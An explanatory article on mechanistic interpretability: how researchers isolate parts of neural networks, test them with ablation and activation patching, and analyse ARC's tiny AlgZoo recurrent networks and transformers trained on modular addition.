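# Isolating and modelling small parts of neural networks

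## What it means to isolate part of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters, example by example, until the program performs well. Developers design the training procedure but don't specify the method of calculation it produces, so researchers have to work that method out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

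A large language model has far too many interacting parts to analyse at once, so researchers pick a sub-system. A sub-system is any part of a network, or small stand-in for one, that they analyse as if they could ignore the rest or hold it fixed. The value of their results depends largely on how accurate that assumption is.

### What a network computes

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. The neuron multiplies every activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a non-linear function to get its own activation. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a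 bias of −0.5, inputs of 1 and 0.5 give a total of 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1. Inputs of 0 and 1 give a total of −1.5, so it outputs 0.

For a whole layer, the same rule is h = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming activations, W the matrix of weights and b the list of biases. The weights and biases stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. With ReLU, the output is a linear function of the input as long as the same neurons stay active, and a different set of active neurons gives a different linear function. A recurrent network applies the same weights at each step of a sequence and carries its activations forward to the next step.

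Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. The final vector is therefore the sum of the token's initial encoding and whatever each component added. A last matrix converts this sum into logits, one score for each possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based their analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on this additive structure, because a sum can be separated into its terms.

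Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one, then scores each key by its dot product with the query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head uses them to add a weighted average of information from these positions to the current one. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one product of matrices determines which positions a head attends to and another determines what it copies, so an analyst can examine the two separately. The MLP expands the vector at each position into a larger set of neurons, applies ReLU or a similar function, and maps the result back into the stream.

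Layer normalisation complicates this sum, because it rescales the stream before each component reads it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the rescaling is close to a constant factor for a fixed input. Analysts usually fold it into the neighbouring weights.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found families of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges, with each neuron in a family responding to a different orientation. Among other tests, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it worked, and the result closely mimicked the original.

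Researchers disagree about what counts as a feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call something a feature only if it cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, and they do not require that a human could name it. Barez and colleagues tie features to concepts and require that changing a feature changes the behaviour associated with its concept, so a direction that merely correlates with a property does not qualify.

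Individual neurons would be more convenient units than directions, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A suspected cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections, which nobody can consider individually.

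A circuit is a set of network components and the connections between them that together carry out a particular computation. Olah and colleagues drew circuits between features, such as the one in InceptionV1 where detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars. In transformers, researchers more often draw them between attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge wherever a later component takes as input what an earlier one added to the residual stream. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They accept that such a circuit depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

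### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test claims about part of a network by interfering with that part. Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with a constant or average, to see what changes. For example, researchers might set one head's output to zero and check whether the model still completes a sentence correctly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a component whose output is normally around some other value. Setting the output to zero may disrupt the rest of the network simply because later layers never received that value in training. Many researchers therefore substitute the component's average output.

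Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input to test how that activation affects the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Ablating the same component would remove everything it carried, including the fact that the sentence is in English. Patching changes only the information that differs between the two prompts, so a different second prompt, such as an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, would identify different components.

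The direction of the swap matters too. Copying activations from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not shows which activations are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way shows which ones the behaviour depends on. The two tests can disagree. Suppose component C fires only if A and B both do. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still wrong, so the first test misses A, but the second finds it. If C needs only one of A and B, the second test misses both, because C still fires when only one of them is replaced.

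Some real models have backup heads, which do little until an experimenter disables another head and then take over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A small drop after ablating a component is therefore weak evidence that the component does not matter. They also stress that a patching result applies only to the prompts tested.

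### Four ways to get a tractable sub-system

The most direct way to isolate a small network is to train one on an artificial task. *AlgZoo*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. A typical task, described in Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026), is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Nothing needs to be cut away because the whole network is small, but it differs from the large networks that people care about. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with at most two layers and also left out the MLP layers entirely, partly because they had had little success in understanding them. They called this omission a major weakness of their work.

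A second approach cuts a subgraph out of a large network according to behaviour. Researchers first choose a task, which *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines as a distribution of prompts, a rule for the correct answer and a measure of success. In early studies, they then found the relevant components by hand, patching one after another. Automated methods such as ACDC remove, one by one, the edges that affect the output least. Researchers test the resulting circuit for faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the whole network's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated.

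A faithful circuit need not be the only one, and its boundary depends partly on how researchers search for it and score it. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The 75 circuits they found differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger, but circuits found on one kind of token worked on the others. In every model above the smallest size, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that used two mechanisms, so the tests can detect such a difference when it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a lenient scoring method, which keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the selected edges, raised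 apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

The third way goes further by reducing a traced circuit to a minimal model, a simplified network or set of equations that keeps only what its makers think is necessary for the phenomenon. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) shows what this involves. The paper traces circuits by replacing the signal on one edge at a time with its average and measuring how far the model's predictions move. After minor alterations, networks confined to the traced circuits kept much of their performance. One of these circuits was an induction head, a two-layer arrangement that finds earlier occurrences of the current item and copies what followed them. In the trained network, its signals ran mostly through an MLP layer that an induction head does not need. A minimal model without that layer would still implement the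 algorithm, but it would no longer show how this particular network carried it out.

Lastly, researchers can change the network, or the way they describe it, so that its parts separate. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, altered the training procedure to favour modular networks, and on simple tasks the modules were visible in a drawing of the weights. However, ordinary training might never have produced the network that this method explains. Other researchers leave the trained network alone and rewrite its activations in new coordinates, which depends on finding suitable coordinates.

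### Near-decomposability

All four routes rely on an idea from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between them are weak. His example was a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Within hours the cubicles in a room reach the same temperature, almost regardless of the other rooms. Over days the rooms even out as well, but by then one temperature per room is enough to describe the building. Simon concluded that each part behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only in an aggregate way in the long run.

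The same thing happens in a made-up recurrent network of four neurons, where neurons 1 and 2 form one block and neurons 3 and 4 the other:

| | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **to 1** | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **to 2** | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **to 3** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| **to 4** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Isolation works well for one step. If the neurons start at 8, 4, 1 and 3, the full network takes them to 5.96, 5.88, 2.06 and 2.10. With the cross connections set to zero, it takes them to 5.92, 5.84, 1.94 and 1.98. The error is under 1% in the first block and about 6% in the second, because the first block is more active and so the second loses more input.

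Separating the blocks works badly over fifty steps. The two blocks of the full network then average 4.26 and 3.74, while the separated blocks have decayed to 2.19 and 0.73. Holding the second block at its starting average of 2, instead of deleting it, is equivalent to mean ablation. This makes the first block exactly right after one step and gives 3.46 after fifty, which is closer but still about a fifth too low. Simon's second proposition also holds. Starting the first block at 12 and 0 instead of 8 and 4 has no effect on the second block, because only the sum reaches it.

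Small weights alone do not guarantee a small error. If neurons 3 and 4 start at 100 and 300, their weak connections contribute 4 of the 9.92 units that reach neuron 1, so cutting them removes 40% of the total. ReLU adds another problem because it is non-linear, and the commentary *Simon on complexity* (2013) identifies non-linearity in general as a difficulty for Simon's view. If neuron 1 has a bias of −5.94, its total in the first example is 0.02 with the cross connections and −0.02 without them, so a difference of 0.04 determines whether the neuron is on or off. ReLU itself never enlarges such a difference, but large weights in later layers can.

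Whether trained networks are nearly decomposable is an empirical question. They may not be, because every component reads from and adds to the residual stream. Simon found a similar problem in economics, where consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors, and he had to loosen his definition to allow for it. But an attention head reads from and writes to only a small subspace of the stream, often 64 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so two heads can share the stream without interacting.

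Whether part of a network can be isolated also depends on the coordinates used to describe its activations. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied recurrent networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks. They tried to disable one task while sparing another, and scored how selective the damage was. In one type of network, removing chosen neurons scored 0.00. Removing chosen directions scored 0.37 after a rotation of the activation space and 0.47 after a more flexible linear transformation. The networks therefore had separable parts that could not be found by selecting neurons. But the two tasks in this comparison were easier to separate because they had no computation in common, and the procedure searched specifically for coordinates that would separate them.

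Simon warned that complex systems without this structure may largely escape our observation and understanding, so the systems we do understand are a biased sample. A circuit may likewise have been published because it was easy to isolate.

### What to ask of an isolated part

Five questions apply equally to a network of ten parameters and to a commercial language model:

- How did the researchers choose the part? A circuit selected for its score on a set of prompts has already passed one test by construction, and only fresh prompts can add to the evidence.
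- What did they assume away? The answer may be whole layers, as with the missing MLPs, or a long tail of weak connections whose combined effect nobody measured.
- What did their model predict, and how did they test it? Predicting the effect of an intervention before carrying it out is harder than describing a behaviour already observed.
- What did it miss? An average score can look excellent while the model fails on a recognisable class of inputs.
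- Did the result hold in larger networks? The same algorithm may reappear there on different components, or in company with other mechanisms that do the same job.

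## Recurrent networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC released AlgZoo, its collection of very small networks, in January 2026 as a challenge to researchers who want complete explanations of large models rather than partial ones that are useful in practice. Language models can easily do the tasks these networks do, so ARC argues that anyone hoping to explain a model with billions of parameters should first be able to explain one with a few hundred. Earlier projects tried to fully understand other small networks, including some trained on modular addition, but ARC doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding most of AlgZoo.

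ARC has spent longest on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. A network with d hidden neurons reads n numbers, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, one at a time. Its hidden state h starts at zero and changes with each number:

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Ahₜ + uxₜ)

After the last number, the network computes one logit for each position, logits = Bhₙ, and its answer is the position with the highest logit. With d neurons and n numbers, the list u holds d input weights, the matrix A holds d² weights between neurons, and B holds nd output weights. There are no biases, so a network with two neurons and two numbers has 10 parameters, one with four neurons and three numbers has 32, and one with 16 neurons and ten numbers has 432. ARC draws the numbers independently from a standard normal distribution and asks why each trained network is as accurate as it is.

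### What ARC counts as an explanation

For ARC, explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. A mechanistic estimate is a prediction of a network's average behaviour deduced from its weights, without averaging over sampled runs. Such an estimate can be very poor. For example, if a network has to pick one of ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that requires no analysis. ARC therefore tests an estimate's quality in two ways.

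One test compares the squared error of a mechanistic estimate with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. Running the 432-parameter network on one sequence takes about 2,900 multiplications. Running it on 10,000 random sequences takes about 29 million, and would typically give its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate passes if it gets as close with the same number of multiplications. An estimate for a single network could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions.

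ARC conjectures that, for any compute budget, some mechanistic procedure can always do at least as well as sampling if it also gets suitable advice about the network, such as a record of its training. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. Winer (2026) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC hopes to estimate how often a powerful model would do something catastrophic, even if this is too rare to show up in any test run. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that the unseen behaviour of a network, or of any piece of it, resembles behaviour already seen. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the analyst may not assume that they are correlated in general and has to derive the correlation from the weights.

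The other test is surprise accounting, which Hilton discussed in a 2024 post and which measures coincidence in bits. A check with two equally likely outcomes counts as one bit of surprise, and a match that would happen by chance one time in 2,048 counts as 11. The total is the surprise in every check that the explanation relies on, plus the surprise that remains in the network's actual accuracy given the estimate. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network, because training can account for that much coincidence.

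### Ten parameters

The 10-parameter network is easiest to understand through a version that ARC wrote by hand, which never makes a mistake. Its two neurons, P and Q, have input weights of 1 and −1 respectively. Each neuron has a weight of −1 from itself and 1 from the other. The logit for the first position is P − Q, and the logit for the second is Q − P.

On the inputs 3 and 1, P and Q hold 3 and 0 after the first step. At the second step, P's total is −3 + 0 + 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and Q's total is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. The logits are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position. This is correct because the second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. For any inputs, P ends at ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and Q at ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so only the one for the smaller number's position is active.

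The trained network's weights have the same signs but less regular magnitudes. ARC rescales its neurons so that the input weights are exactly 1 and −1, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Each neuron's weight from itself then lies between −1 and 0, and its weight from the other neuron is at least 1.

Each pair of inputs can be plotted as a point on a plane, with x₀ across and x₁ up. Without biases, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the difference between the two logits is a linear function, a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ both positive. In four of the wedges, only one neuron is active at the end, and the signs of its output weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, which contain the diagonal x₀ = x₁, both neurons are active, and the network is right throughout only if a₀ equals a₁.

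ARC found that the two coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2,048. In each of the two wedges, the line where the network switches its answer is therefore at an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian to the diagonal, and the network is wrong only on points between that line and the diagonal. A pair of independent normal numbers is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the combined angle of the two regions where the network is wrong, about 1/2,048 of a radian, divided by the full circle, 2π. This is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured.

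This estimate easily beats sampling, since ARC needed only a handful of operations and 13,000 random runs would on average contain a single error. For the surprise count, ARC charged the following:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in magnitude
- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges
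- 22 bits for the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the two diagonal wedges, at 11 bits each

The total is about 40 bits, though 36 might be fairer because the four comparisons in the outer wedges follow from the weights already checked. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to bring the coefficients together in both diagonal wedges. ARC gives no independent measurement of that optimisation, so the verdict of full understanding is partly a judgement.

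### Thirty-two parameters

ARC's method for the smallest network amounts to checking every wedge. This would fail on much deeper networks because the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth, so the checks would soon involve more bits of surprise than the weights contain.

ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work of analysing the 32-parameter network, which is right 98.5% of the time. The hand-written network above has an exact symmetry, since exchanging P and Q has the same effect as reversing the signs of both inputs, so checking half the plane is enough. Using an approximate symmetry introduces some error, and the analyst has to decide whether the reduction in work justifies it. ARC used different sets of symmetries to produce two estimates of the accuracy, which took different amounts of work. It reports that the estimates roughly match sampling and that it "more-or-less"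 has a full understanding of the network, though it is less sure of this than for the smallest network. The analysis also enabled ARC to write an improved network by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

### A readable corner of the 432-parameter network

The largest of the three networks reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many linear regions to check one by one, even with symmetries, so ARC looked for groups of neurons with a recognisable job. Neurons 2 and 4 form such a group because they receive almost nothing from the other 14. Rounded to whole numbers, their rules are:

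- new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
- new neuron 4 = ReLU(input − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Suppose the inputs are 0.5, 2 and 1, and both neurons start at 0. After the first input, neuron 2 is still 0 and neuron 4 is 0.5. After the second, neuron 2 is 0.5, the previous sum of the two neurons, and neuron 4 is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, the amount by which the new input exceeds the previous maximum. After the third, neuron 2 is 2, and neuron 4 is ReLU(1 − 2) = 0 because 1 doesn't exceed the maximum. The sum of the two neurons after each input is 0.5, 2 and 2, which is the largest input so far, or 0 if every input so far has been negative.

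Neurons 6, 7 and 1 take input from this pair. The table gives their rounded rules, where n2 is the previous value of neuron 2, and so on.

| | Rule | After 0.5 | After 2 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neuron 2** | ReLU(n2 + n4) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Neuron 4** | ReLU(input − n2 − n4) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Neuron 7** | ReLU(n2 + n4 − input) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Neuron 6** | ReLU(n2 − input) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
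| **Neuron 1** | ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 − input) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 7 equals the maximum so far minus the latest number. Neuron 6 equals the same difference when the number just before the latest is left out. At the end of the example, neuron 7 is 1, so the last number is not the largest. Neuron 6 is 0, so the last number is the largest when the 2 is left out. The last number is therefore the second-largest.

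Neuron 1 extends the pattern by one place. Its first four terms add up to the maximum that neuron 6 had just used, which leaves out one number, and that number is third from last once the next input arrives. ARC calls these maxima leave-one-out maxima. They help because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum is then the second-largest number. The floor at zero is a small flaw, because in about 1% of sequences the second-largest of the ten numbers is negative, and the leave-one-out maximum is then zero whatever that number was.

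Neurons 2 and 4 are isolated in only one direction, which is a weaker condition than near-decomposability. Other neurons depend heavily on the pair, but the pair's behaviour depends only on its inputs, so an analyst can work it out without knowing how the rest of the network uses its output.

### Where the analysis stalls

This approach covered only five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have strong connections to many neurons at once, so no similar group stands out. ARC generalised the idea into a hand-written network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy, but it uses 22 neurons, so the trained network cannot be using the same construction. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to hand-written ones.

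The rules above also introduce errors by rounding weights near 0 or 1 to whole numbers. The network applies its weights ten times, and each neuron added to the account carries over errors from the neurons it takes input from. ARC did not work out how large these errors become, but says they grow more significant for the more complex neurons. Without knowing their size, and without an account of the other 11 neurons, ARC could not adequately estimate the network's accuracy from what it knew. It says it would regard an estimate that matched sampling for this network as a major research breakthrough.

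### Proofs instead of estimates

A stricter alternative is to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is long because even four numbers between 0 and 63 allow about 17 million inputs. A shorter proof has to use facts about the weights to cover many inputs at once, and it usually guarantees a lower figure. The length of a proof and how close its guarantee is to the true accuracy together measure how good the underlying explanation of the network is.

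Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tried them on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was again the build-up of small errors with no visible structure. A proof has to allow for the worst case, so if ten neglected terms each lie between −0.01 and 0.01, it must allow for a total as large as 0.1, although ten independent terms of that size would typically add up to about 0.02. A mechanistic estimate may use the smaller figure if nothing in the weights suggests that the terms are related. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) took this approach to a network with the same task and tried to estimate, without a guarantee, the average probability it assigns to the correct answer.

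### Is this too much to ask?

ARC's standard gives little credit for what most people would call understanding. The account of neurons 2 and 4 lets anyone predict their activations on a new sequence, at least approximately, but it earns no credit under either test until someone extends it to the rest of the network. A computer could also check thousands of linear regions and match sampling without helping anyone understand how the network works. ARC more or less accepts this, describing its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

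Still, comparing error rates exposes a gap that wouldn't show up in a verbal account. A network that worked as the leave-one-out story describes would be wrong 1% of the time, but the trained network is wrong almost five times as often. We can't tell from the story which sequences cause the extra errors, and anyone worried about a model's rare failures needs to know that. Without a numerical target, a researcher could easily have stopped at five neurons and declared the network solved.

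The requirement to match sampling is harder to defend for explanations meant for people. Deduction is worth the effort for behaviour too rare to sample, but anyone can measure the average accuracy of a 432-parameter network in a moment. An estimate of the average can also be right for the wrong reasons, although ARC's procedure of testing on many noisy versions makes this less likely. It might be fairer to require that the explanation predict which inputs the network gets wrong and how ablating a neuron changes its answers. The five-neuron account doesn't meet that requirement either.

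### Readers' attempts

Several people took up the 432-parameter network after ARC posted its challenge on the forum LessWrong. One reader studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the largest and second-largest numbers so far account for most of the signal passing from the hidden state into them. The signal is roughly a weighted sum of these two numbers, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. This fit explains 99.2% of the variance (R² = 0.992), but only about 95% on some subsets. The reader only partly understood how the network's weights produce this pattern. The reader left ten neurons unexamined and did not investigate how the network tracks the second-largest number's position, which it has to output.

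To explain how the network computes position, Martin Keane sorted the neurons into comparators, "wave" neurons and "bridge" neurons, with neurons 2, 4 and 9 as special cases. Keane found that ablating almost any neuron sharply reduced accuracy. In Keane's account, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the sequence goes on, and the output weights convert the angle into a position. An offset about a quarter of the size distinguishes sequences where the largest number comes before the second-largest from those where it comes after.

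Keane also set every input to zero except the largest two, which raised the network's accuracy to 100%. So the errors depend on the eight smaller numbers, which the network should ignore. Zeroing them made the mechanism much easier to see but removed the failures that an accuracy estimate has to count.

Keane's analysis covers far more of the network than ARC's analysis of five neurons, but both relied on patterns observed in sampled runs. One commenter asked Keane to turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights. Keane responded by working out which neurons are active at each step. Once those are known, the whole calculation is linear and can be done with standard matrix methods. The result described the network's dynamics in more detail but did not estimate its accuracy.

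### Random networks and the White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC made more progress on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights over normally distributed inputs. Their method describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts from the known cumulants of the input and updates them at every layer, exactly for the weights and approximately for ReLU. For instance, if a neuron's value before ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate without running the network that its average after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

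With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient for four. At eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Sampling with N runs is worse than guessing zero when an event's probability is below 1/N. With similar compute, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with a relative error of under 30%.

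Hilton, Christiano and Wu opened a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on these algorithms (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026). Entrants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average output of each final neuron within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, but the organisers expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

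In the contest's first phase, however, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Many entrants used cleverer ways of choosing inputs than picking them at random. Four teams used the same set of 66,048 directions, spread very evenly around a sphere. One entrant proved that no fixed set of that size with positive weights could do more than about 0.02% better.

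*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a participant's survey of the published methods, compiled with help from a language model. One team replaced the means and covariances in a formula-based method with their true values at every layer. Even with these exact values, the method would have come only about fifth. Another team improved how the formulas handle fourth-order cumulants and cut the error by 77% compared with the third-order method of Wu and colleagues, but the remaining error was nearly eight times that of the evenly spread directions. The survey leaves out methods that entrants did not publish, and jamesrahenry notes that most of the high-scoring entries came with no explanation.

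These results are consistent with Wu and colleagues' guarantee, which applies when a network is wide enough for its depth. AIcrowd made the second-phase networks four times wider and half as deep to give formula-based methods a better chance. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and no final results for either phase appear to be public as of early December.

A conjecture in the theory behind the contest has also been refuted. ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, if only slightly. This would have given researchers a formal property to search for in place of the vague word "mechanistic". Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample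 does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a mechanistic estimator do as well as sampling.

Nobody appears to have met the 432-parameter challenge yet. Wu and colleagues list trained, narrow and very deep networks as open problems for their approach. The 432-parameter network is trained, has only 16 neurons, and applies its weights ten times in a row.

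## Networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, for example, the modulus is 12, so 11 + 3 gives 2. In the version that interpretability researchers usually study, a network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, where p is prime, and has to output c = (a + b) mod p.

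Modular addition became a popular task because of grokking, a late jump in training from memorising to generalising. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small artificial datasets and found that some went from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen examples long after they had overfitted the training examples.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained on the task with p = 113. The network reads a, b and an equals sign, and has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and no layer normalisation. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon fitted the training pairs, but its accuracy on the others approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Unlike ARC's 432-parameter network,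 it uses a method that can be described in a few lines.

### Adding on a circle

The method places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 around a circle and adds them as angles. Each number a is at angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. Consecutive numbers are next to each other on the circle when k = 1, and the angle between them doubles when k = 2.

1. The embedding, which is the network's first matrix, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
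2. The attention heads and MLP multiply these values and combine the products to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)). This step is linear, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c.
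4. The logit for c is the sum of these terms over several frequencies, that is, a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns. Since p is prime, that happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the right answer always gets the highest logit.

Take p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1. The embedding gives cos(3w) = −0.901 and sin(3w) = 0.434 for a, and cos(5w) = −0.223 and sin(5w) = −0.975 for b. The first identity gives 0.200 + 0.423 = 0.623, and the second gives −0.097 + 0.878 = 0.782. These are the cosine and sine of one seventh of a turn, which is where the number 1 sits. The logits are:

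| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **logit** | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The network answers 1, which is 8 mod 7.

### Why one frequency is too weak

The right answer scores 0.38 higher than the next best when p = 7, but only about 0.0015 higher when p = 113, because the nearest wrong answers on the circle then score cos(2π/113). Changing k doesn't widen this gap, because it only changes which wrong answers are nearest. At k = 14, for example, they are the ones 8 away from the right answer, since 14 × 8 = 112, which is one less than 113.

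The wrong answers that score close to the right one differ between frequencies, so adding the scores across frequencies separates the right answer from all the others. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. The network of Nanda and colleagues uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, off by 16, scores about 2.59, a gap of about 2.4.

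In principle, a network could use only one frequency if its weights were very large. For softmax to make the right answer 100 times as probable as its nearest rival, the gap between their logits must be about 4.6. One frequency would have to be multiplied by about 3,000 to produce that gap, whereas each of the five needs multiplying by only about 2. Training with weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, discourages the single-frequency solution.

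### The evidence in the weights

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of p numbers as a sum of waves. A random list would need all 56 available frequencies. The embedding contained noticeable amounts of only six, and later parts of the network used five of those. The matrix from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of cosine and sine waves at those five frequencies, and the remainder was under 0.55% of the matrix's size.

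They then checked the intermediate steps. Along the directions that the output weights read, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were well described by products of waves at a single frequency. In two of the attention heads, both the strength of attention to a rather than b and the copied information were waves, so these heads did part of the multiplication.

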